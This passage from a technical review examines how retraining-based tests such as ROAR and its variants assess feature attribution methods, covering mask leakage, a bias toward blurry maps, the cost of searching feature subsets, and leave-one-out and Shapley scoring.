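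One fix is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. In Cai and colleagues' illustration, which uses a photograph labelled "kite", ranking pixels by the absolute value of their Integrated Gradients scores and removing 90% of them brought retrained accuracy to 6% below random removal. This agrees with what Hooker and colleagues found when they squared the scores. Hooker and colleagues took this as a sign that attribution scores are better read by size, ignoring the sign. Cai and colleagues argue instead that the signed scores were right and that the test is at fault because it removes only the features with the most positive scores.

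Ranking by size does not help with redundancy, so Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain. In that test, only the top-ranked features need to be useful, and the deleted ones can be useful too. Hooker and colleagues think the test discriminates poorly, but Cai and colleagues report that among signed rankings it puts Integrated Gradients first on all three of their small datasets, while ROAR ranks it anywhere from first to last among the three methods.

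They count this as a success because Integrated Gradients has the best theoretical justification and so should score best. That reasoning is close to circular, since an empirical test is meant to find out whether the theory holds for real networks. Their figures contain a better check. Removing the top 90% of the pixels leaves the bottom tenth, so the ROAR result for a ranking is also the keep-and-retrain result for the same ranking reversed. Each cell in the table gives the retrained accuracy (in %) when only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels is kept, followed by the accuracy when only the bottom-ranked tenth is kept.

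| Ranking | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.62 | 63.34 | 60.19 |
| Gradients | 94.38 / 88.93 | 72.58 / 74.05 | 60.42 / 62.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 97.34 / 89.30 | 83.45 / 84.16 | 62.71 / 65.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.99 / 97.02 | 83.86 / 79.54 | 71.99 / 60.66 |

On STL-10, the reversed SmoothGrad ranking scores three points higher than the original. On CIFAR-10 the two score about the same, both 20 points above random. When a ranking scores no better than its reverse, the test is weak evidence for that ranking, whatever order it puts the methods in. Integrated Gradients passes this check on all three datasets, most clearly on STL-10, where its bottom tenth scores no higher than a random tenth. It makes sense to run both tests and to trust a ranking that does well on both. Cai and colleagues take a similar approach with a pair of tests, one of them called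 KAFT-C, that take less compute and adjust only the last layer of the original model.

The sign problem explains why the lowest-ranked pixels can be useful, but the 20-point advantage over random on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly large for a tenth of an image. The new model may also be using something other than the pixels.

### Labels that can be read from the mask

The position of the removed pixels can reveal the label, a problem Rong and colleagues call class information leakage. In their example, an object appears in either the left or the right half of an image, and the label is the side it appears on. A good attribution method highlights the object, and ROAR paints it grey. The retrained model can then predict the label from the position of the grey patch alone. Accuracy stays at 100%, so a perfect explanation is scored as worthless.

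Let M be the mask, the record of which pixels are missing. The altered image and the mask together carry a certain amount of information about the label C. One can count it by starting with the mask and adding what the image contributes, or by starting with the image and adding what the mask contributes. Both ways must give the same total:

I(M; C) + I(x′; C | M) = I(x′; C) + I(M; C | x′)

The vertical bar means "given". Rearranging gives the identity on which Rong and colleagues base their analysis:

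I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is what ROAR measures. The first term on the right is what it should measure, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the information the mask still adds once the altered image is known.

If the mitigator is as large as the mask term, the two cancel and the test works as intended. With grey filling, the mitigator is zero because the altered image already reveals the mask, so the mask adds no further information. The whole mask term then goes into the score. In the left-or-right example with equally common labels, the remaining pixels carry no information and the mask carries one bit, so the measured total is one bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

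To measure the effect in practice, Rong and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white patterns showing which pixels were removed. The masks came from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each used alone and with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. With masks from SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They then trained a small second network to identify the missing pixels in grey-filled images. It made almost no errors, so the mitigator must be close to zero in real images too.

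The way the masks are made helps explain such a high figure. In the procedure of Hooker and colleagues, the original model predicts a class from the intact image, for both training and test images, and the importance scores explain that prediction. The prediction is usually right, so the mask carries information about the correct class that the model drew from the whole image.

The experiment shows that the information is there, but it doesn't prove that a retrained model uses it when pixel values are also available, although it very likely does. For more direct evidence, Rong and colleagues replaced the grey filling with noisy blends of neighbouring pixels, which are much harder to spot, and retrained. With grey filling, the removal test's ranking of the eight methods was uncorrelated with the reverse test's ranking (−0.01). With blended filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Among the four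 methods based on Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad went from last place to first in the removal test, and VarGrad came last. Because the order can change this much with the filling, the low scores ROAR gave SmoothGrad can't be taken as a finding about SmoothGrad.

Leakage also makes the comparison with random removal unfair. A random mask contains no information about the label, while any attribution method scores worse the more its masks depend on the class. This could explain much of the worse-than-random performance that Hooker and colleagues reported. The sign problem would produce the same pattern, and the published experiments do not separate the two causes.

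Masking can also leak the label in text, in a slightly different way. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a measure that marks "bad" as important in negative reviews. Masking then removes the word from the negative reviews but leaves it in the positive ones, where it may occur in a phrase like "not bad", so "bad" becomes a sign of a positive review. The same effect occurs with the stroke that sevens share with ones. Madsen and colleagues computed their importance scores for the correct label instead of the predicted one to keep the model's mistakes out of the result, but this ties the mask even more closely to the correct label. In some of their curves, performance rose as more words were masked, which lost information alone can't explain. For example, RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly at 60% masking.

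They found such rises mostly in the artificial bAbI stories and considered this somewhat encouraging. They also argue that leakage can only make a measure look less faithful than it is. That is true of a single measure, but the test is mainly used to compare measures, and a measure whose masks leak less can rank above a more faithful one.

No way of filling in the removed pixels can eliminate the leak completely, because the remaining pixels and the mask both depend on the label and are therefore related through it. At best, the altered image reveals nothing about the mask beyond what the label reveals.

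### A preference for blurry masks

A mask that contains no information about the label can still get a good score if it has the right shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing random parts of the photographs in CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species. One method removes scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy (in %) of models retrained on the altered photographs.

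| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| Random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Removing a rectangle that covers 30% of the photograph lowers accuracy far more than removing scattered pixels that cover 90%. This is again due to redundancy. Intact neighbours largely make up for a missing pixel, whereas a rectangle removes the neighbours too and may cover the bird's whole head. ROAR therefore scores the rectangle as a vastly better explanation, although neither method uses any information about a model. In the 2019 experiments on Birdsnap, a different collection of bird photographs, the best attribution methods reduced accuracy to about 5% at 90% removal, and a random rectangle does roughly the same here. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, but the figures support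 early reviewers' suspicion that coarse maps would score well for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

Song and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument based on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let A be an attribution map for an image X, and let Z stand for the model and the attribution method that produced it. If someone alters the map to Ã without looking at the image, the label or the model, then

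I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

The altered map cannot contain more information about the model than the original map, so any improvement in its ROAR score must come from something else.

A small example shows that this can happen. An input has two features, each the result of a fair coin toss, and the label is the first feature. The explanation ranks feature Z as more important, where Z is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The map is (2, 1) if Z = 1 and (1, 2) if Z = 2, so anyone who sees the map knows Z. ROAR removes the higher-ranked feature. If Z = 2, it removes the second feature, and a retrained model predicts the label perfectly from the first.

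Now suppose we replace both entries of the map with their sum, which is always 3, and subtract a tiny amount from the second entry. The new map is the same for every value of Z, so it contains no information about the model. But its first entry is always larger, so ROAR always removes the first feature. The retrained model can then only guess, which gives the new map a better score than the original.

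The processing improves the score because it happens to favour the feature that determines the label. If it had favoured the other feature, the score would have been very poor. The example proves that a map can score better without being more informative, but we can't tell from it how often this happens with real images.

Song and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They took nine maps, including squared versions of the usual methods and controls such as an edge filter, and blurred each in two ways. A Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling replaces it with the highest score nearby. With three removal fractions (10%, 30% and 50%), this gave 81 comparisons between a blurred map and the original, each averaged over five trials. The table shows how often the blurred map led to lower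 accuracy, and so to a better score. The second row is for ROAD, Rong and colleagues' variant with blended filling.

| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts show only the direction of each difference, and Song and colleagues note that some differences are small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. Squared Grad-CAM was the exception, with inconclusive results on every dataset. Its maps already have such low resolution that further blurring hardly changes them. The ROAD figures show that hiding the mask does not solve this problem. A blended filling may conceal where the hole is, but a large hole still covers more of the bird than many small ones.

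Song and colleagues then measured blurriness directly using each map's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, which is low for blurry maps. For the unprocessed maps, they fitted a straight line relating total variation to retrained accuracy and calculated R², the share of the variance in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Share removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CUB-200 |
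|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

You can predict most of a method's ROAR score from the blurriness of its maps alone. But each line is fitted to only a handful of methods, and the correlation could arise if the better methods also produced smoother maps. The filtering experiment makes that less likely to be the full explanation, because it changed the blur while keeping the method the same.

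The argument from information theory does not rule out that blurring an attribution map improves it. Averaging noisy measurements also discards information, yet it usually gives a better estimate. If a raw attribution map is a noisy record of what the network relied on, a blurred version may rank features better even though it contains less information. Some of the improvement in the 81 comparisons could therefore reflect better rankings. This objection does not apply to the random rectangle, because it contains no signal for averaging to recover.

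Song and colleagues recommend using ROAR with caution rather than abandoning it. They advise against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone and say papers should report total variation alongside the scores. Reporting it would be useful in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, for example, which takes the lowest area under the ROAR curve as proof that its method best identifies the features behind the model's decisions. That conclusion would be much stronger if the rival maps were equally smooth. Song and colleagues tested only images, where neighbouring features resemble each other, and they expect the bias to look different in text or graphs.

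### Shifting images instead of deleting pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) stop deleting pixels altogether, whereas the repairs described so far change the order of removal or the filling. They object that a pixel keeps all its information until it is deleted. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. A model can tell them apart until both of the first two pixels are gone. A map that scores the pixels (1, 2, 0), matching the real difference, therefore gets the same result as one that scores them (2, 1, 0).

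GOAR subtracts a scaled copy of the attribution map from the image, so every pixel changes in proportion to its score. The result no longer looks like a natural image, and the subtracted map leaves traces that a retrained model could use to guess the label. To remove these traces, Park and colleagues add a little noise and restore the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. They then retrain at increasing scales and count how many examples the new models have misclassified at the current scale or any smaller one. The count is cumulative because an image becomes recognizable again when the scale is large enough.

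One test mixed increasing amounts of noise into the correct importance map for an artificial dataset with 64 features. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level, while GOAR scored the cleaner maps higher. Another test used OpenXAI, a benchmark that takes its correct answers from models simple enough to read, such as logistic regression. On its Adult dataset, GOAR's results had a correlation of 0.97 with the overlap between each method's top features and the true ones. For ROAR the correlation was −0.75, so it tended to give better scores to methods with less overlap. GOAR was less accurate on whether methods got the signs right, with a correlation of 0.15 on the same data.

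The diffusion step is essential. When Park and colleagues left it out, every attribution method did worse than random, as in ROAR, and the retrained models had learned to detect grid-like patterns. The step is also the method's weak point because it takes three to four minutes per pass over CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, and Cai and colleagues object that a generative model prevents the experimenter from precisely controlling what is removed. Park and colleagues accept pixel removal if the aim is only to rank individual pixels, as long as users remember that it cannot distinguish between maps that differ only in how they weight the relevant pixels.

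In GOAR's results on real data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently do best. In the keep-and-retrain experiments of Cai and colleagues, Integrated Gradients came first of three methods and plain gradients came last. Both groups were trying to correct ROAR, and they used MNIST and CIFAR-10, though with different networks.

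## How many retrainings are needed, and why all subsets are out of reach

ROAR and its repairs all train new models, and the number of trainings limits what they can establish. Comparing attribution methods takes a number of trainings proportional to the number of methods, which requires a lot of compute but is feasible. Finding which set of features matters most takes roughly twice as many trainings with each additional feature.

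### The cost of comparing given rankings

Each point on a ROAR curve needs its own altered dataset and several trainings. For a whole study, the total is

trainings = methods × removal fractions × tests × datasets × runs

where "tests" is 1 for removal alone and 2 if the experimenter also runs keep-and-retrain. For the 2019 study by Hooker and colleagues, this gives 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 2,700 trainings, half of them for ROAR itself. The reference accuracies on intact images took another 30. Each ImageNet run lasted 32,000 training steps and each run on the two smaller datasets 20,000, so the study needed about 65 million steps in all.

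The formula does not include the number of features. Adding one more method requires 150 more trainings in this design, whether the images have a thousand pixels or a million, although each training takes longer on larger images.

Scoring the images also takes compute. A deletion test needs scores for only a sample of test images, but ROAR needs them for every training and test image, or 1.33 million images per method on ImageNet. Plain gradients take one backward pass through the network per image, Integrated Gradients with 25 steps takes 25, and SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, with 15 noisy copies, takes 15 × 25 = 375. A typical ImageNet training goes through each image about 90 times, so scoring with the most demanding of these methods takes roughly as much compute as four trainings. That is still far less than the 50 trainings each method then needs on each dataset. Recursive ROAR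 has to repeat the scoring after every removal step, and it cannot run the steps in parallel.

With slower attribution methods, scoring alone can take too long on a large dataset. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that solves a separate optimization problem for each image. It took 24 seconds per 224 × 224 image on one graphics card, so scoring all of ImageNet would take just over a year. Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10, citing the computation that retraining requires. On ImageNet, they compared feature rankings using only tests without retraining.

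### Counting the subsets

Let v(S) be the accuracy of a model trained using only the features in the set S, with the same features for every input. If the data have d features, there are 2^d − 1 non-empty sets, of which

C(d, k) = d! / (k! × (d − k)!)

contain exactly k features. The "most important" k features could be the ones that give the highest accuracy on their own or the ones whose removal leaves the lowest. In either case, an exhaustive search has to train C(d, k) models. Princeton University's *Exhaustive Methods* gives the example of choosing ten features out of 100, for which there are more than 10^13 possibilities.

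The table shows how long it would take one machine to train a single model on every non-empty subset, at ten minutes per training.

| Features | Example | Non-empty subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | a small table | 8,191 | 57 days |
| 20 | a slightly larger table | 1,048,575 | 20 years |
| 196 | a photograph cut into 14 × 14 patches | about 10^59 | about 2 × 10^54 years |
| 50,176 | the pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph | about 3 × 10^15,104 | about 10^15,100 years |

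Testing only sets of one size still takes too many retrainings, because there are about 10^27 ways to choose 20 of the 196 patches. Adding machines extends the search by only a few features. A thousand machines would finish the 20-feature search in a week, but with 30 features they would again need 20 years.

An exhaustive search also makes it more likely that some subset will score well by chance. Princeton University warns that repeated use of the same test data can favour features that suit those data but are not the best in general. Suppose 1,000 subsets are equally good, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the highest measured accuracy will be more than three points above that subset's true accuracy.

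These counts are a bigger problem for retraining than for tests that only query an existing model. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, studied a neural network with 16 inputs that describe electron collisions. They could compute exact SHAP scores quickly with 2^16 = 65,536 evaluations of the fixed network, but training 65,536 networks would have been slow. They compared six attribution methods in tests without retraining, but used ROAR for only two of them because retraining takes so much computation.

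ROAR has even more possible deletions, because it removes different features from each input. In a table with 13 columns and 1,000 rows, there are 13^1,000 ways to delete one entry per row, or about 10^1,114. Searching them for the lowest accuracy would be pointless anyway, because the pattern of deletions can lower accuracy whatever the columns contain. For example, an experimenter could delete column 1 from the positive training rows and column 2 from the negative ones, then do the opposite in the test data. A new model can learn to predict the label from which column is missing, and it will then be wrong about nearly every test row. ROAR avoids this particular problem because the attribution method chooses the deletions by the same rule in both sets.

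### What a ranking leaves untested

A ranking defines a series of nested feature sets: the top feature, the top two, and so on. ROAR removes a few of these sets, one at a time, and retrains the model without each. It can therefore show that removing the top features of one ranking lowers accuracy more than removing those of another, but not that any ranking puts the most important features first.

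In the 2019 study, when 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image were removed, removing those ranked highest by VarGrad on plain gradients lowered accuracy the most, but some other choice of pixels may well lower it more.

### Why small subsets do not settle large ones

Testing features only singly or in pairs would save trainings, but the results for larger sets cannot always be worked out from those tests. Two invented datasets show why. In the first, A and B are independent fair coin tosses, and the label is their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they agree). In the second, A always equals the label, and B is a copy of A. The table gives v(S) in % for the best possible model.

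| Features in S | Exclusive-or | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 50 |
| A | 50 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 100 |
| A and B | 100 | 100 |

With the exclusive-or label, each feature looks worthless on its own, although the two together determine the label. With duplicates, each feature looks worthless when removed from the full set, because its copy remains. An experimenter who drops every feature that looks worthless will therefore lose all the information in the exclusive-or case if the test uses each feature alone, and in the duplicate case if the test removes each feature from the full set.

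The exclusive-or example extends to any number of features. Suppose a dataset has 20 coin tosses, and the label shows whether an odd number of a particular ten came up heads. Any set that lacks even one of the ten gives no information about the label, so an experimenter could spend eight years training models on all 431,909 non-empty sets of fewer than ten features, and none would do better than guessing. Starting from the full set and removing one feature at a time is much faster here, because accuracy drops to chance when any of the ten is removed. This method fails, however, if every feature has a copy in the dataset.

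Real data resemble the duplicates far more often than the coin tosses. In Hama and colleagues' collision data, only eight of the 16 inputs are independent, and the rest are transformations of those eight. When they ran ROAR on these data, the prediction error rose in an almost straight line from the full set of features to none, so removing top-ranked features raised the error about as much as removing low-ranked ones. They also ranked features by signed scores as a control, expecting this to do worse than ranking by absolute size, but it did nearly as well.

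They offer two explanations: neither attribution method can identify the important features, or the remaining features make up for the removed ones. ROAR cannot distinguish between the two. An exhaustive search could, because it would show whether removing any particular set of a given size reduces performance much more than removing the others. For 16 features, this search would take 65,535 trainings per run.

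### Any ordering of the subsets is possible

Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, proved that awkward cases occur even without artificial labels, in normally distributed data. The subsets of a set of measurements can have any order of error rate in which adding measurements never increases the error. For every such order, there is a problem with two normally distributed classes, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix K, in which the subsets have exactly that order.

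Problems of this kind are about as simple as classification gets, because the best classifier is linear. If the classes are equally common, its error rate is

error(S) = Φ(−√(μ_Sᵀ K_S⁻¹ μ_S))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ_S and K_S contain only the entries for the measurements in S.

For example, let A have a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and let B and C each have means of 0.9 and −0.9. All three have a variance of 1. Within each class, A is independent of the others, while B and C have a correlation of −0.5. The formula gives these accuracies.

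| Measurements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A | 84.1 |
| B | 81.6 |
| C | 81.6 |
| A and B | 91.1 |
| A and C | 91.1 |
| B and C | 96.4 |
| A, B and C | 98.0 |

A is the best single measurement, but B and C are the best pair because their errors tend to have opposite signs and cancel out. No ranking can identify both the best single measurement and the best pair, because a ranking that puts A first can't have B and C as its top two.

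Cover and Van Campenhout concluded that no known procedure that selects k measurements step by step, without trying every possibility, is optimal even for normal data. Their theorem also implies that in some problems every set of k features beats every smaller set and loses to every larger one, while the sets of size k can rank in any order. Comparisons with smaller or larger sets then don't show which set of k features is best, so a procedure that only compares error rates would have to train and test a model on all C(d, k) sets of that size to be certain.

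Finding the best subset can be hard even when evaluating each one takes almost no computation. For example, choosing the k columns that minimize the squared error of a linear regression is an NP-hard problem. If an algorithm could always solve it in polynomial time, where running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's size, it could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no such algorithm is known. This is a worst-case result, and a particular dataset may be much easier.

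### Conditions that make the search easier

The easiest case is when v(S) is additive, meaning each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. The experimenter can then train one model per feature and take the top k features. Duplicate features and exclusive-or labels both violate this condition.

Monotonicity, a weaker condition, requires only that adding features never lowers v(S). It lets a search method called branch and bound skip some sets. Suppose the task is to find the best five of 20 features, and one set of five has already reached 90%. If a model trained without features A and B reaches only 85%, no set of five that lacks both can exceed 85%. That single training rules out C(18, 5) = 8,568 of the 15,504 candidates.

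In practice the savings may be small. When features are redundant, models still do well without many of them, so the bound rarely excludes anything. Models trained on finite data also violate monotonicity. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) removed eight of 17 features one after another, and their model's score rose from 0.987 to 0.996, which they attribute to reduced overfitting. A search that relied on strict monotonicity could have skipped the better feature sets.

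Greedy forward selection is much cheaper. It starts with no features, adds the one that raises v(S) most, and repeats. Ranking all d features this way takes d(d + 1)/2 trainings, or 210 for 20 features. The result has a guarantee if v is submodular, a property that *Heterogeneous Measurement Selection for Vehicle Tracking using Submodular Optimization* (2019) defines as

f(X ∪ {s}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {s}) − f(Y)

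whenever Y contains X but not s. In other words, returns diminish: a feature adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that includes it. If f is also monotone and equals zero for the empty set, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best value possible for k features. Here the relevant value is the accuracy above guessing. In the example with three measurements, greedy selection of two gains 41 points over guessing, compared with 46 for the best pair.

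Weak submodularity relaxes the condition by a factor γ between 0 and 1. For any sets S and T that do not overlap, it requires that

Σ [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)] ≥ γ × [f(S ∪ T) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over the features j in T. The guarantee then falls to 1 − e^(−γ). With the exclusive-or label, A and B add nothing separately and 50 points together, so γ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

These conditions are useful when the value of a set has a known formula. In the vehicle-tracking paper, this value is the logarithm of a determinant, which measures how precisely the selected measurements locate a vehicle. *Submodular Observation Selection and Information Gathering for Quadratic Models* (2019) proves that several standard measures of estimation error lead to additive, submodular or weakly submodular criteria. The accuracy of a retrained network has no such formula. In general, checking the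 inequality for every pair of sets would require the exhaustive search that greedy selection is meant to avoid.

The guarantee also applies only to choosing which features to keep. ROAR removes features, and if v has diminishing returns, the damage from removal has increasing returns. For example, removing one of two duplicate features does no harm, but removing the second as well may do a lot. A greedy search for the most damaging set would therefore skip both copies and start with a minor feature that has no copy.

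For images, even greedy selection is infeasible if each pixel is a feature. A full forward ranking of 50,176 pixels would take 1.26 billion trainings, or about 24,000 years at ten minutes each. Recursive feature elimination needs only one training per pixel, but that would still take almost a year.

Finding the smallest set of features that preserves full accuracy can take fewer trainings than finding the best k features. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, call a search over all subsets computationally infeasible and instead test whether each feature still adds anything when all the others are present. This takes d + 1 trainings. If there is only one smallest sufficient set, then under standard assumptions it consists of exactly the features that add something. When two features are duplicates, there are two such sets, and the method would discard both copies.

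Zheng and Raskutti also introduce a condition called null monotonicity, under which a feature that adds nothing to one set adds nothing to any larger set. A search could then rule out a feature the first time it added nothing. The exclusive-or label violates this condition. They derive the condition from two assumptions, that dependences between variables never cancel out by accident and that the label does not influence any feature. But the derivation does not account for features that help only by cancelling noise in others, like the 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset.

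### Where retraining is still practical

The number of retrainings is manageable for small tables. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) used 13 features, such as the difficulty of the problem and the student's past accuracy, to predict whether students of an online tutoring system would answer the next question correctly. They used XGBoost, a program that trains sequences of decision trees quickly, and deleted whole columns from the training and test data instead of replacing their values.

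Each run involved 90 trainings: 24 on the top features from four rankings, 60 on randomly chosen features, five on thematic groups of features and one on the full set. With 15 runs on each of two datasets, the total was 2,700 trainings. Training on all 8,191 subsets in every run would have taken about 91 times as many.

The table shows results for the larger dataset, which has 2.57 million answers from 18,022 students. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With all 13 features, the AUC was 0.777. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for decision trees. Split gain measures how much a feature improves the trees' fit during training, and permutation importance measures how much worse the model performs when the feature's values are shuffled.

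| Features removed | TreeSHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

All three rankings clearly beat random removal, but none is best throughout. Removing the top seven features by permutation importance hurt performance more than removing the top seven by TreeSHAP, so the TreeSHAP seven cannot be the seven that matter most. The permutation importance seven might not be either, because each run tested at most 14 of the 1,716 possible sets of seven.

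The thematic groups show a similar gap for pairs. Removing the two difficulty features, which TreeSHAP ranked first and eighth, lowered AUC by 0.056, slightly more than the 0.053 lost by removing TreeSHAP's top two. On the smaller dataset, the losses were 0.041 and 0.029. The two difficulty features are correlated, so when only one is removed, the model can partly replace it with the other. Testing all 78 pairs on both datasets would have taken 2,340 trainings, fewer than Padi and colleagues used.

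Padi and colleagues also discovered an error because the removal test failed. An early version of the difficulty features had accidentally revealed each row's own label to the model, and AUC on the test data fell to about 0.63.

*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) used retraining to compare four ways of scoring features for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The tests kept between 10% and 100% of the features in each row, in steps of ten points. Ten levels, four methods, 12 datasets and 20 runs require 9,600 forests. The paper's own method ranked first on average at every level summarized. When only the top 10% of the features remained, its average rank was 1.25, compared with 2.17 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, and 2.83 for TreeSHAP.

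Scoring, rather than training, was the bottleneck here. On four of the datasets, LIME took between 0.11 and 0.24 seconds per row, at least 15 times as long as TreeSHAP, so Liang and colleagues capped every dataset at 2,000 rows. They also tested the retrained forests on unmodified test rows. This prevents a forest from using the pattern of removed values to predict the label, but it reintroduces distribution shift, because the forests were trained on rows in which averages replaced most values.

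Choudhary and colleagues came closest to an exhaustive search. They wanted to know how few of 17 behavioural features, such as the rate of mouse movements, are enough to tell whether a human, a conventional bot or an AI agent is using a website. They trained a small tree-based model on every set of up to five features:

17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 + 6,188 = 9,401 models

That is 7% of all the subsets. They also ran backward elimination, which starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one that matters least. This needs at most 152 trainings for 17 features. The table compares F1 scores, averaged over the three classes. F1 combines the share of a class that the model correctly identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

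| Features kept | Best of all subsets | Backward elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

The greedy search did well down to three features and then fell behind. The comparison is a little unfair, because the greedy search also had to keep detecting every agent for as long as possible, while the best subsets in the middle column did not. The best pair that detected every agent scored 0.926. Greedy forward selection failed completely. It stopped after one feature, and the model trained on that feature detected every agent only because it labelled every visitor an agent. This happened partly because the scoring rule gave detection a hundred times the weight of F1.

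The smallest differences in the table mean little, because the test set had only about 460 sessions and Choudhary and colleagues picked the winners on the same test data they used to report the scores. The gap between 0.991 and 0.989 is roughly one session. The results also depend on the type of model. Choudhary and colleagues' main detector was a transformer, a larger neural network, and they judged that training it 9,401 times would take too much computation. They retrained it on only three of the selected sets. On those sets, it scored 0.91, 0.89 and 0.97, compared with 0.926, 0.904 and 0.991 for the tree-based model.

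## Retraining on fewer subsets, or more cheaply

An experimenter who cannot train a model on every subset can train on a few well-chosen ones, or reduce the compute each training run needs. An invented dataset with three features is enough to compare the main options. Feature B is an exact copy of A, and C is a weaker feature that corrects some of A's mistakes. The table gives v(S), the accuracy (in %) of a model trained on each subset S.

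| Features in S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 50 |
| A | 80 |
| B | 80 |
| C | 60 |
| A and B | 80 |
| A and C | 90 |
| B and C | 90 |
| A, B and C | 90 |

The best pair is C with either copy, and the worst is A with B.

### Leaving out one feature

The cheapest option compares the full model with a model that lacks one feature:

importance of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Here N is the set of all d features. Scoring every feature takes d + 1 trainings. Statisticians call this method leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. In the example, C scores 10, while A and B both score zero because each has a copy. An analyst who discards every feature that scores zero is therefore left with C and an accuracy of 60%.

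Exact copies are rare in real data, but correlation has a milder version of the same effect. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, work it out for a linear model. If a feature has a variance of 1, a coefficient of β, and a correlation of ρ with one other feature, then leaving it out raises the mean squared error by

β² × (1 − ρ²)

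In one simulation, the outcome is 1.5·X₁ + 1.2·X₂ + X₃ plus noise. If the features are independent, their scores are 2.25, 1.44 and 1. If X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, their scores fall to 0.43 and 0.27, so X₃ looks the most important although it has the smallest coefficient.

These low scores correctly measure how much worse predictions would get if only this one feature were no longer available. A hospital that wants to drop an expensive test needs that number. But the scores mislead when used to decide about several features at once. For example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression*, describe a program that evolves formulas by random changes and uses importance scores to decide which parts to protect. They warn that leave-one-out scores can leave several correlated parts unprotected at the same time.

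### The Shapley value of a retrained model

The Shapley value measures what a feature adds to every possible subset of the others and takes a weighted average:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. If the features are added in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. SHAP uses the same formula to explain the output of one fixed model, whereas v(S) here is the accuracy of a model trained on S. The calculation for A follows.

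| Features already present | Weight | Gain from adding A | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 | 30 | 5 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

A and its copy B therefore get 15 points each. C adds 10 points no matter when it is included, so it gets 10. The three values sum to 40, the full model's gain over guessing.

The copies no longer score zero, but they split the 30 points that A would get without B. With ten copies, each would get 3 points and rank below C. A feature's Shapley value thus depends partly on how many similar columns happen to be in the dataset.

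The ranking also fails to identify the best subset. A and B have the highest values, yet together they are the worst pair. Each value is an average of what a feature adds across subsets, but choosing a pair depends on what each feature adds to the other.

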